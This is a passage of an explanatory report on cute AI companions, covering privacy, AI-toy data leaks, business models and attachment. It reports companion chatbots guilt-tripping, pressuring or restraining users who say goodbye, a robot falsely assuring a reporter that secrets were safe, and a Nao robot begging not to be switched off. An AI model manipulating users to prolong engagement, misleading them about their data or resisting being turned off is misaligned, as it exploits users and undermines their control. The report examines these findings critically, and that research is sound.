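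Sumner draws mainly on a novel, Samanta Schweblin's *Little Eyes*, in which people buy toy animals that strangers remotely control and see through. The novel makes the danger vivid, but it is not evidence about real buyers, and not all its characters are naive. One woman realizes that her toy crow will learn her voice, clothes and routine, and decides to treat it only as a pet.

Anyone who buys the Aqara kitten knows it is a camera, because they wanted one. Its ears seem more likely to mislead a visitor or a child than the owner. But people buy a companion robot for company, so they can more easily forget that it has a camera.

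### Does a cute robot seem less intrusive?

In *A Qualitative Observational Video-Based Study on Perceived Privacy in Social Robots*, Oslo researchers Lindblom, Van Otterdijk and Torresen (2024) describe a laboratory study of how people respond to actual robots. Fifty people with little or no experience of robots watched PLEO, a small robot dinosaur; Pepper, which looks like a child; and TIAGo, which is mechanical and asymmetrical.

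The participants thought PLEO preserved their privacy best. They saw Pepper as more invasive than PLEO but less so than TIAGo, which they found hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that a cute appearance may lead people to trust a robot more and so share more data. They link this to Lacey and Caudwell's dark pattern and warn of "data myopia", or short-sightedness about data.

Qualitative studies are good for finding out what people notice and how they reason. Lindblom's team used the responses to list the characteristics people associate with robots that do or do not respect their privacy. But the study cannot show how strong the effect of cuteness is, or even that cuteness was the cause. PLEO also differs from TIAGo in size, shape and movement, and people may have reasonably concluded that a toy dinosaur collects less information than a more complex machine.

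Pepper's result is a problem for the thesis, because a childlike robot should have done well if babyish looks were enough to put people at ease. Perhaps people expect a humanlike robot to watch and listen as a person would, in which case anthropomorphism and cuteness would have opposite effects. The study also dealt with perceptions of privacy, so the claim that people would tell PLEO more is the researchers' inference. The mixed results on trust in baby-faced robots are another reason to be cautious about that inference.

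People are also aware of some of the risks. In *Is it always watching?* (2025), a study of privacy concerns about social robots in the home, about half of the participants worried about the robots' audio and video collection, and one wondered how much privacy a person gives up just by being in the same room as a robot. But no participant mentioned risks specific to AI, such as a model memorising sensitive information during training and revealing it to other users.

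Some participants disliked the idea of a robot collecting their data but thought it was inevitable. This resignation could lead to the same behaviour as charm. One owner may leave a robot's microphone on because the robot is adorable, and another because every device in the house seems to be listening anyway. Making the robot plainer might change the first owner's behaviour but not the second's.

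### Playful apps and human faces

Two experiments show that design can affect people's caution or openness, but neither isolates the effect of cuteness. In the first, 216 people signed up for a simulated fitness app. Researchers randomly assigned them to versions with different amounts of two kinds of interactivity, according to Penn State's *Interactive apps, AI chatbots promote playfulness, reduce privacy concerns*. "Message interactivity" ranged from simple questions and answers to a chat that built on what the person had already said. "Modality interactivity" meant features such as clicking on images and zooming in.

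The participants then used seven-point scales to rate statements such as "I felt using the app is fun" and one about whether the app might misuse their information. Interactivity made the app seem more playful, and people's privacy concerns fell. The more connected chat distracted people from the information they were giving away, although the researchers had expected it to make them more vigilant. The two kinds of interactivity together could make people pause, and the researchers use this result to argue for prompts in the middle of conversations.

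Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is fairly good evidence that an engaging exchange reduces people's stated concern. The study doesn't show that a cute exchange would do the same. Playfulness overlaps with whimsical cuteness, but a quick-witted chat can be fun without making people feel tender. The ratings also measured how worried people were, not how much they disclosed.

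The second experiment, reported in *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (Schlögl, 2023), did measure disclosure. Schlögl, Anna Stock and Aleksander Groth had 178 people answer a chatbot's questions in writing and let them skip any question. The chatbot appeared as a stylised photo of a woman, a picture of a robot or a plain filled circle. The researchers counted the words in each answer and assessed how much it revealed.

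People told the chatbot more when it had the woman's photo, especially about their greatest fears. They were most evasive when it had the robot picture. Of the 66 people who saw the robot, 10 (15.15%) skipped at least one question or gave an empty answer, compared with 6 of 52 (11.54%) for the circle and 6 of 60 (10%) for the photo. These differences amount to only a few people, and the longer answers about fears are the more interesting result.

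Schlögl's team varied how human the chatbot looked, not how cute it was. If the result carries over to robots, a company that wanted people to reveal private information might do better with a human face than with a furry one. Both experiments are more relevant to cute toys that hold conversations than to those that don't.

Schlögl's team studied disclosure because talking openly can help people in mental health care. Much of the danger of sharing personal information comes from what happens to it afterwards.

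### What AI toys have leaked

In January 2026 two security researchers found that anyone with a Google account could log in to the internal control panel of Bondu, a company that makes an AI plush toy. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) quotes the company's description of its product as a "soft, cuddly toy". Thacker (2026), in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, a first-hand account by one of the two researchers, lists what they could see:

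- transcripts of every conversation that any child had held with the toy;
- children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes, and the names of family members;
- the goals that parents had set for their children, and the names that children had given their toys;
- information about each device, including its location as estimated from its internet address.

The researchers could also restart the toys and update their software. A separate flaw let them retrieve a child's profile by guessing an identification number. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) reports more than 50,000 exposed chat logs.

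The exposure was serious, but Bondu took the panel offline ten minutes after receiving the full report, and its access logs showed no intruders besides the two researchers. Bondu automatically deleted audio recordings after a set period, and Thacker found no way to listen in through a toy's microphone. Thacker adds that Bondu's privacy policy seemed to disclose what the company collected, though few parents were likely to have read it. Bondu's whole team also had access to the data because everyone shared customer support work, so strangers could read a child's conversations even without the flaw.

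The following month, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Miko, which makes a talking robot for children. According to the letter (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026), their staff found what appeared to be all of the toy's audio responses on the open internet. Anyone could download Miko's side of thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of conversations dating back to December 2025. The letter does not describe recordings of the children's own voices, but Senator Blumenthal's office said in *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data* that the responses often included names and details of what the children had talked about. Miko took the files down after receiving the letter.

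The largest exposure involved Eiliko, a companion robot made by Energize Lab. A Greek report, LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026), describes the robot as cute, small and white, with big, bright eyes. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Verge, reports that security researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots. The exposed data also included more than 31,000 profiles of children, email addresses, photographs of children and short audio recordings.

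Energize Lab's system had also analysed the conversations and recorded users' jobs, relationships and personality traits. One entry described a 52-year-old customer service worker who had trouble trusting relatives and "currently feels isolated". To verify the flaw, a reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. When the reporter asked whether it passed on what it heard, the robot answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal produced the full transcript within minutes.

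Parts of Lacey and Caudwell's argument fit these cases well. Companies do collect emotional information through appealing machines. The Eiliko profiles contained it, and Miko's privacy policy, as the senators quote it, allows the company to gather data on users' "emotional states". Owners can also be badly mistaken about how much control they have. Azdoufal remotely rewrote the memory of the reporter's robot, which then said that the Earth was flat.

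But companies can leak data from devices that nobody finds cute. Fortune (2026) reports that earlier in 2026 Azdoufal tried to steer his DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a games controller and gained access to nearly 7,000 of the vacuums in 24 countries, including live camera feeds, microphones and floor plans. Sumner describes a fault in February 2024 that showed about 13,000 owners of Wyze security cameras footage from other people's homes. Weak security caused all of these exposures. Cuteness could have made the toy leaks worse by encouraging families to confide more, but nobody knows what the same families would have told a speaker that wasn't cute.

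In a June 2026 op-ed about "dangerously cute" house robots, the law professor Ryan Calo argues that cuteness helps persuade people to let a device into their home, but that the danger comes from the device itself. Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to 'cuteness' could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026) quotes his view that the underlying problem with any technology in the home is that someone else designed it and controls it.

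### How to test the claim directly

It is reasonable to suspect that cuteness leads people to hand over more data or take less care of it, but this is an inference from the evidence. The Oslo study gives some support to the idea that a cute robot seems less intrusive, and the leaks show that the data is worth protecting.

An experiment could test that link by changing only how cute a device is. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) offers a model. In that pilot study, 14 people gave feedback on a cute robot and a control version built on the same base, and rated each one's cuteness before and after. The Aqara camera could also be tested with and without its removable kitten ears.

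Researchers could build a companion robot with two removable shells, one cute and one plain, and keep the camera, voice, software and privacy settings identical. They would first check that people found one shell cuter but did not think it more humanlike or less capable of recording. Then they would assign the shells at random and let people live with the robots for a couple of months.

The researchers should record what people do: whether they allow the company to store video, open the privacy settings, answer optional personal questions, or switch the robot off when visitors come. The study would need far more than 14 people. Suppose that half of the owners of the plain robot agree to store video, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% among owners of the cute one. By the standard formula, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

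(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385 people

At the end, the researchers would also ask owners what the robot had recorded, where the recordings went and who could see them. If owners of the cute robot shared more and knew less about where their data went, that would strongly support Lacey and Caudwell. If they shared more but understood the arrangement just as well, cuteness would look more like part of an exchange they knowingly accepted than a dark pattern. If the two groups behaved alike, the leaks from AI toys would be a reason to demand better security regardless of how the toys looked.

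## How do companies turn affection into time and money?

When people grow fond of a machine, the company behind it can gain their time and money as well as their personal data. Makers of AI pets and companion apps mainly earn money by selling devices, charging for subscriptions, selling extras inside an app and showing advertisements. All four can bring in more when users feel that the machine needs them.

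### Four ways to earn from a companion

A company that sells a device earns most of its money when someone buys it, so it gains mainly from the tenderness people feel in the shop or while watching a video. It gains less from the hours owners later spend with the device, unless they buy more products, as some do. Xinhuanet's *AI陪伴“火”了，靠谱吗？* (2026) describes Wang Shihang, a student who bought six AI companion products within a year and spent more than 7,000 yuan (about $1,000) on them.

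A subscription pays for every month in which the user does not cancel. If the same share of subscribers cancels each month, the average subscriber stays for

1 / (monthly cancellation rate) months

If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts 10 months. Lowering that rate to 8% extends the average to 12.5 months, so the company earns a quarter more from each subscriber at the same price. Even a little reluctance to cancel is therefore valuable to the company, and an owner who thinks of cancelling as abandoning a pet is likely to be reluctant.

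In-app purchases, such as outfits, virtual gifts and upgrades, let users spend money on a character they are fond of. Advertisers pay for attention, so a user who sends ten more messages is worth more to the company than one who leaves. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six popular companion apps. Three of them, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, carried advertisements, and five sold premium extras.

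Ai Qi, a lecturer in journalism at Shandong Normal University, told Xinhuanet that people use companion products more often than AI tools, stay with them longer and more reliably become subscribers. Ai also warned that if a company ties a machine's emotional responses closely to spending, it may end up designing the machine to coax money out of people. These are Ai's opinions, reported in a news story without supporting figures.

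CFi.CN's *AI陪伴机器人2026规模落地 家庭入口价值将爆发* (2026), an item on a Chinese financial portal, gives investors a similar account. It summarises a research report predicting that makers will move from selling hardware to selling subscriptions, accessories and spin-offs from their characters. It advises investors to track how many owners keep using the robots and renew their subscriptions. To show that the model can work, it claims that 90% of owners of Lovot, a Japanese companion robot, still use it after three years, for more than an hour a day on average. The portal doesn't name the report's author, so the Lovot figures are weak evidence.

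A company can profit from affection without manipulating anyone. An owner who enjoys a robot will also keep paying for it, and both sides may be content. But a company can't tell from revenue whether people stay out of pleasure, guilt or curiosity. If it tests different designs and keeps whichever holds users longest, it could end up with a manipulative one without anyone planning it.

### How big is the market?

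Estimates vary widely, partly because "AI toy", "AI pet" and "AI companion" cover different products.

| Who produced the figure | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Moojing Market Intelligence | Online sales of AI toys, first half of 2026 | 850 million yuan, up 183.9% on a year earlier |
| Shenzhen Toy Industry Association and JD | AI toys in China, 2030 | More than 10 billion yuan |
| Shenzhen Toy Industry Association and JD | AI toys worldwide, 2030 | More than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) |
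| Not named by CFi.CN | AI companions worldwide, 2034 | $435.9 billion, up from $37.7 billion in 2025 |

The Moojing figure comes from Xinhua's *AI "pets" for China's lonely carve out market of their own* (2026) and the two forecasts for 2030 from Xinhuanet. A trade association and an online retailer have an interest in optimism, but their forecast for China fits current sales. It assumes growth of more than 70% a year. Working back from 10 billion yuan in 2030 at that rate gives

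10 billion / 1.7⁴ ≈ 1.2 billion yuan in 2026

and Moojing counted 850 million in the first six months alone. Whether such growth can last four more years is another matter. The $435.9 billion forecast must include far more than toys and pets, and without a named producer there is little reason to rely on it.

According to makers' figures reported by Xinhua, companies have sold more than 300,000 units of Fuzozo, a palm-sized talking toy that people can hang from a bag; more than 100,000 of Loona, a robot that follows its owner around the home; and nearly 40,000 of Ropet, a furry desktop robot. The business is still small compared with spending on live pets. China Daily's *AI pet mkt cat's meow for the lonely* (2026) reports that people in Chinese cities spent 312.6 billion yuan on dogs and cats in 2025.

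He Jiabin, the chief executive of Ropet's maker, told Xinhua that companion products can start with a narrower range of tasks than household robots, which must handle unpredictable homes. A company can therefore sell one years before it could sell a robot that does the laundry. But most of the value of a machine with few practical uses depends on its owner's feelings, and the owner may not become attached to it. A technology blogger who uses AI toys heavily told Xinhuanet that a visible power socket can spoil the impression of a pet, and that such a toy may go unused within hours.

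### Hunger, reproaches and new outfits

The Tamagotchi, released in 1996, was an egg-shaped toy with a baby alien on a small screen. The alien died if its owner failed to feed and look after it. In the podcast episode *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Karpas (2026) revisits the toy with archive recordings of the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who argued that people credit a machine with life and mind if they can interact with it, even if it has very little intelligence. The original Tamagotchi was a single purchase, so owners paid no more if they looked after it for longer. A virtual pet with a subscription or an online shop can turn the same care into income.

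Current AI pets have milder needs. The iMoochi, a furry robot that the phone maker Nubia launched in July 2026, simulates hunger, yawns and reacts to changes of temperature. Buyers may not tolerate much more. Wang Yimeng, an office worker in Shanghai who bought a Ropet, told China Daily that it "won't die, get sick or shed" and that this certainty appealed to her more than the responsibility of a real pet. Makers therefore have to give their robots enough needs to keep owners interested, but not so many that they recreate the responsibility buyers wanted to avoid.

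A mascot can put similar pressure on people to finish a task. The language-learning app Duolingo sends reminders in the name of its cartoon owl, Duo, some of them written as if Duo were disappointed that the learner has stopped practising. Wang and colleagues describe how people form a one-sided personal connection with a brand account that keeps the same personality over time. Media researchers call this parasocial interaction, and it may be why a cartoon's disappointment affects learners. Duolingo's learners signed up to practise, so a reproach may serve their goal as well as the company's. It is harder to defend in an app designed only to increase use.

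As a robot pet develops, its owner has more to lose by giving it up. Casio's Moflin develops on a 50-day timetable, so an owner who gives up on day 40 abandons forty days of care, and one who switches to a rival's robot has to start again with a newborn. Memory has the same effect in talking toys. Chen Yuechong, whom Xinhua interviewed, tried several chatbots before buying three Fuzozos, because she wanted a companion with a physical presence that would remember what they had shared. The longer such a toy stores an owner's stories, the more the owner would lose by leaving it, even for a better one.

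Chen also buys the Fuzozos clothes and accessories to match the preferences they mention, and has put a tiny wooden bed next to her own. The toys often talk about returning to their home planet to play a water-gun game, so she built them a play scene out of modelling clay to keep them happy on Earth. Chen seems to enjoy all this, and the clay scene presumably earned the company nothing. But a toy's remarks about its taste in clothes are in effect requests for clothes, and if its maker also sells them, the remarks are advertisements from something the owner loves.

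Games combined these techniques before AI pets did. FarmVille 3 is a free mobile game in which players raise animals and can pay for extras. In *When it's Cute but also Dark*, Stockman, O'Connell and Nottingham (2024) found many forms of cuteness throughout its design. They also traced the game's history and finances, and concluded that the business had a clear interest in owning and controlling player data. Like Lacey and Caudwell, they propose that cute design may be a dark pattern. They see a risk to adults as well as children, and want regulators to consider that cultures differ in what they find cute.

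Stockman and colleagues base their argument on an examination of FarmVille 3 and its business, not on an experiment with players. The game is cute and its maker has an economic interest in players' attention and data, but that doesn't establish that the cuteness serves that interest. Players may return for the rewards, and might do so even if the game weren't cute.

### What happens when users say goodbye

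The most detailed evidence on how an emotional appeal affects time spent comes from De Freitas and colleagues, who studied the moment when a user tells a companion app that they are leaving. People close a browser tab without warning, but many say goodbye to a chatbot out of politeness. Across three sets of conversations, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of them, and in more than half of the longest conversations on some platforms. De Freitas said in Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) that an app that makes money from engagement is "tempted to leverage" the moment when a user says goodbye.

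The researchers first audited six of the most downloaded apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. They had a language model play the user, chat for four exchanges and then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies independently, with very high agreement, and found six manipulative tactics:

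- **Premature exit:** the reply suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- **Fear of missing out:** the reply hints at something the user will miss, such as a selfie.
- **Emotional neglect:** the reply implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot.
- **Pressure to respond:** the reply demands an answer, for example about where the user is going.
- **Ignoring the goodbye:** the chatbot carries on as if the user had said nothing.
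- **Restraint:** the chatbot writes as though the user needs its permission to leave, or describes grabbing the user's arm.

PolyBuzz used at least one manipulative tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average for these five apps is 37.4% in the latest version of the paper and 43% in an earlier version. The average excludes Flourish, which produced no manipulative replies. With Flourish included, 374 of 1,200 replies were manipulative, or about 31%.

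Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a type of company that commits itself to a public purpose as well as profit. It sold no premium extras at the time. The researchers chose it as a contrast, expecting it to behave differently. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave, but it differs from the other apps in purpose, finances and tone, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the difference in behavior.

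The audit does not show why the other five apps replied as they did. De Freitas and colleagues say that the tactics could come from the companies' instructions, from training that rewards engagement or from unplanned behaviour of the models, and that designers may not know how common they are. On Character.ai, users create the characters, and the researchers chose popular ones at random. Some of the replies in which a character grabs the user's arm may therefore come from a possessive lover that another user wrote for role-play. The company still profits if the user stays, but such replies are not necessarily company policy.

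Three experiments then measured the tactics' effects on 3,458 US adults, after exclusions (the paper's abstract rounds this down to 3,300). In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a kind goodbye or one of five manipulative lines; the researchers didn't test ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then end the chat or continue for up to ten minutes. In the last experiment, 1,137 other people saw similar replies from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

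| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
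| Restraint | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |

(Ignoring the goodbye made up the other 3%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.)

All five lines kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The widely quoted 14-fold increase is the result for messages under fear of missing out:

(3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23 ≈ 14.7

The multiple is large because people who got the neutral goodbye sent almost nothing after it. The most effective line kept people chatting for an extra 82 seconds and about three and a half messages. That is little time for one person, but it could matter to a company with millions of users who say goodbye every day.

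The extra messages also include attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75.4% of them the user repeated that they were going. Many users were just being polite. One told the chatbot that it had "been more than enough", and another, after the line about the grabbed arm, offered to come back after 8 p.m.

Anger and curiosity explained most of the extra engagement. Participants rated their anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment after the chatbot's reply, and the researchers tested which of these feelings accounted for the effects. Anger was associated with more messages and more words but not with more time, perhaps because people stayed just long enough to object. Curiosity explained why people stayed after the hint that Jessie had one more thing to say. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The enjoyment result matters because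 the companies' best defence would have been that people stayed for pleasure.

In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" line raised curiosity from about 50 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment at about 57. The line worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so this tactic does not need an established bond.

Needy wording ("I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!") kept people for less time than any of the other manipulative lines. It also made them much more inclined to drop the app and complain about it to others, and only the line about grabbing the user's arm drew a worse reaction. Participants who discussed the first experiment on Reddit called Jessie clingy and whiny, and one compared it to a former partner who had threatened suicide. But people had known Jessie for only a quarter of an hour, and the researchers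 point out that guilt usually requires closeness, so a plea from a companion of two years might have a different effect.

Messages that played on fear of missing out kept people longest and made them no more likely to leave the app. De Freitas told Karpas that people are poor at noticing this kind of manipulation, but people who read the line in isolation did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though they didn't hold it against the app. HBS AI Institute's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of a later talk on the research, adds that people who perceive an intention to manipulate are less likely to stay out of curiosity. Users who recognize the manipulation can therefore resist it to some extent.

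In the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas advised companies to reconsider these tactics, or perhaps to use only some of them. A company that chose among them on commercial grounds would drop the most offensive messages, which plead with users or describe grabbing their arm, because they drive customers away. It would keep the hint of a secret, which is the most effective message and doesn't drive customers away.

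### A robot that begs

A plea may have more force when it comes from a robot in the same room. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested a plea from Nao, a small humanoid robot. Eighty-five people, nearly all of them students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot cried out, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said that it was scared.

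Of the 43 people who heard the robot's plea, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no plea. Those who switched it off waited an average of 10 seconds before trying if it had begged, and under 5 seconds if it had not. Some who left it on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will, but others were curious about what it would do next, were surprised, or worried about doing something wrong.

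Horstmann and colleagues also varied the robot's manner. With some people it joked and talked about its own tastes, and with others it was polite and businesslike. The friendly manner made people like the robot more, but it did not make them more likely to leave it on. Those who liked the robot more reported more stress afterwards. People hesitated longest, about 14 seconds on average, when a businesslike robot suddenly begged. The researchers suggest that the outburst clashed with the impression people had formed.

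The experiment is good evidence that a plea can change how people treat a machine, because participants were randomly assigned to hear it. But 30 of the 43 people who heard it still switched the robot off. The others lost nothing by leaving it on during a laboratory visit, which is much easier than paying a monthly fee to avoid upsetting a pet. People with strongly negative attitudes to robots also didn't hesitate any longer when the robot begged than when it didn't, so a plea seems to work best on people who are already well disposed to robots, as most buyers of AI pets presumably are.

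### Does a cute look sell?

Marketing researchers have more often studied appearance. Nenkov and Scott's *So Cute I Could Eat It Up* (2014) reports four studies in which whimsically cute products made people more indulgent. In a campus taste test, people who used an ice-cream scoop shaped like a smiling woman served themselves about 30% more than people with a plain scoop, according to Dawn's *Different kinds of cuteness*. Ihara and Nittono describe another of the studies, in which people who saw a whimsical gift card chose entertaining films more often than people who saw a babyish one.

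Nenkov and Scott argue that whimsical things make people think of fun, and that people thinking about fun look for ways to reward themselves. Baby-like things make people think of vulnerability and care, and did not increase indulgence. A big-eyed, helpless robot should therefore be less likely than a jokey mascot to weaken people's self-control. The robot could still encourage spending on itself, which these studies did not test. In later work, Scott and Nenkov explored whether reminding consumers of their responsibilities could curb the indulgence.

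Babyish and whimsical cuteness both seem to make people more willing to buy a product. Ihara and Nittono list about ten papers in which a cute design or character raised the intention to buy, at least under some conditions. Chou and colleagues (2022) found this effect with both kinds of cuteness, though babyish products made people feel more soothed. Lee and colleagues (2018) found it for cute-shaped jelly, and Marquis and colleagues for insect crisps in cute packets. In experiments by Li and colleagues (2022), cuteness did not directly change how good people thought digital products were, so it may help sell a gadget without convincing people that it works well.

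Almost all these results come from asking people what they would buy, without requiring them to spend any money. They also concern a first purchase, such as a robot bought for its cute shell. That sale brings the maker one payment, while income from subscriptions and upgrades depends on what happens in the following months.

In *The cuter, the better?* (2022), Yu, Xu and colleagues tested a product closer to an AI pet. They showed 284 Chinese users of voice assistants an advertisement for a smart speaker that was plain, had round eyes, or looked like a cat with ears. In every version the speaker welcomed its owner home and played a birthday song. The design affected how cute people found the speaker. Those who found it cuter were more eager to buy it, partly because it felt more like company. The link was weaker among people who thought the speaker likely to fail.

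The experiment randomized which speaker people saw, but not how cute they found it. The link between perceived cuteness and buying therefore has the same weakness as the correlations in Perugia's survey, since people may have found the speaker cute because they already liked it.

Zhou and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Ihara and Nittono, studied virtual pets that raise money for charity or help the environment when people play with them. A cuter pet gave people a stronger sense of a relationship with it and made them more willing to help others online, so cuteness can also serve a good cause. This study is the most direct evidence here that a pet's looks can encourage a parasocial bond. *Loneliness to consumption intention* argues that AI characters may strengthen such bonds further because they answer in real time and adapt to the user, which makes the relationship seem mutual.

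Cuteness may also make customers more willing to wait. In *So cute, I could wait*, 160 people imagined standing at the end of a long restaurant queue while a television showed either a lion cub or an adult lion. Ihara and Nittono report that across their experiments, cute pictures and products made people more patient, apparently by making them feel supported. An app that shows a kitten while it loads might benefit in the same way, but waiting calmly for a meal is very different from spending a whole evening with a chatbot.

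### The look and the words

The experiments on purchases mostly varied how something looked, while those on goodbyes and begging varied what a machine said. Yu's speakers had different faces and the same script. Horstmann's robot looked the same whether it pleaded or kept silent. Jessie was text in a chat window, and the researchers changed only its last line, so the 14-fold increase can't be credited to cuteness. There is therefore some evidence that a cute look leads people to buy and to feel a bond, and better evidence that an emotional appeal leads them to stay or to leave a machine running.

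None of these studies varies a cute look and needy words separately in the same experiment. Lv and colleagues, who found that people forgive a cute assistant's failures, changed its appearance, voice and language together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The closest experiment Ihara and Nittono describe is one on organic vegetables by Lei and colleagues (2024). People were willing to pay more when a babyish design came with a message about what they stood to lose, or a whimsical design with a message about what they stood to gain. At least on vegetable labels, then, looks and words can evidently influence each other's effect.

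To separate them, researchers would need four versions of one AI pet: cute or plain, each with either a neutral goodbye or a plea. They could then calculate how much more the plea achieves in a cute body:

(cute with plea − cute with neutral goodbye) − (plain with plea − plain with neutral goodbye)

A result close to zero would mean that the plea is equally effective in any body, and that the fur and big eyes matter mainly for sales. A positive result would mean that cuteness makes the plea more effective. That is plausible, because people found Jessie's neediness irritating in a chat window but may tolerate it from something that resembles a kitten. A negative result is also possible. Horstmann's participants hesitated longest when the plea came from a robot that had shown no feelings before, and an owner whose pet whimpers every evening may learn to ignore it.

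## Does attachment to a cute AI become emotional dependence?

Owners of cute machines have named them, taken them on business trips, paid strangers to repair them and held funerals for them. These are signs of attachment, which can be harmless. There is much less evidence that attachment turns into emotional dependence, and hardly any that cuteness is the cause when it does. The best trials tested chatbots with no cute body. In the largest trial, a warmer manner made people a little sadder to stop using the chatbot but had no detectable effect on their general wellbeing over a month.

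### How researchers measure dependence

Someone who is emotionally dependent on a machine can't easily loosen the bond and suffers because of it, so a questionnaire has to measure more than fondness. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, built a 20-item scale for Chinese college students. Its four parts cover loss of control, withdrawal symptoms, use of the chatbot to change one's mood, and negative effects on the person's life. Researchers can add a separate questionnaire about contact with family and friends to find out whether the machine is displacing those relationships.

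*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* measured dependence with only four statements. One was "I find it difficult to stop or limit my conversations with AI", and another described feeling unsettled when the usual app was unavailable. The study recorded frequency of use separately, because someone can enjoy a chatbot every day without losing control of the habit.

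People can also form a habit around something they aren't emotionally attached to. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that the study had 183 participants and that, at a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

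Strong affection is just as poor a sign of dependence, but some questionnaires count it as one. The scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) lists "I regard this AI as my emotional companion" under emotional dependence, next to statements about anxiety at losing the AI. A contented owner who could easily give up a robot would agree with the companion statement.

People who call themselves dependent on AI are not necessarily emotionally dependent on it. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who called themselves dependent disagreed, on average, with the items on a dependence scale. When asked whether they felt "emotionally dependent" on chatbots, they gave a median answer of 1, the same as people who did not call themselves dependent. Many may have meant that they relied on AI to get things done.

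Researchers mix up these meanings too. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found no shared definition. The studies used labels such as "dependence" and "addiction" for compulsive use, handing over one's thinking to AI, and emotional bonds. Almost all were surveys, and more than half had student participants. A student who panics when ChatGPT fails the night before a deadline might score high on withdrawal without feeling any tenderness towards it.

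Researchers also disagree about attachment. De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four signs psychologists use to recognise an attachment relationship: they keep the companion close, feel distress when they lose it, turn to it for comfort (a "safe haven") and draw confidence from it to deal with the rest of life (a "secure base"). De Freitas concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative.

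Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, set a higher standard for attachment. They would want an experiment showing that people under stress seek out their own robot and that an identical robot without the shared history does not serve as well. They also define a weaker tie, a social bond, which requires that the person prefer one particular robot and that the robot have a measurable effect on the person's body, such as a calmer response to stress. They found no human-robot pair in the literature for which researchers had established both. Many owners are clearly attached in the looser sense of having a lasting emotional bond, but that is not the same as dependence.

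### Does cuteness predict attachment?

The most direct evidence comes from *The role of cuteness on consumer attachment to artificial intelligence agents* (Yim, Cui and Walsh, 2023), a survey of people who already used AI agents. Babyish and whimsical cuteness each predicted stronger attachment, and trust seemed to explain the link. People who found their agent cuter trusted more that it meant well, and those who trusted it were more attached. Attached users reported more satisfaction and commitment, used the agent more often and were more inclined to buy what it recommended.

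The study was a cross-sectional survey, which means that it captured people at a single point in time. The researchers analysed the answers with structural equation modelling, a method that estimates how strong each link is in a chain the researchers have drawn beforehand:

cuteness → trust → attachment → satisfaction, use and purchases

As with Perugia's survey of robot photographs, the method cannot confirm the assumed direction of cause and effect, since people may come to find an agent cute because they are attached to it. An enthusiastic person may also rate cuteness, trust and attachment highly, which would make the three ratings correlate even if none of them caused another.

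Surveys of current users can also make cuteness look more effective than it is, because people who found a cute agent cloying may already have stopped using it. If cuteness charmed half of buyers and drove the other half away, a survey of the remaining users would include only the charmed half.

Experiments that varied how cute a robot looked have had mixed results for trust, so the link from cuteness to trust is less certain than the survey suggests. The survey's final outcomes, frequent use and willingness to buy, are marketing measures. They could accompany dependence, but they could equally result from a good product. The survey therefore supports a link between cuteness and attachment, but doesn't show what happens to attached users later.

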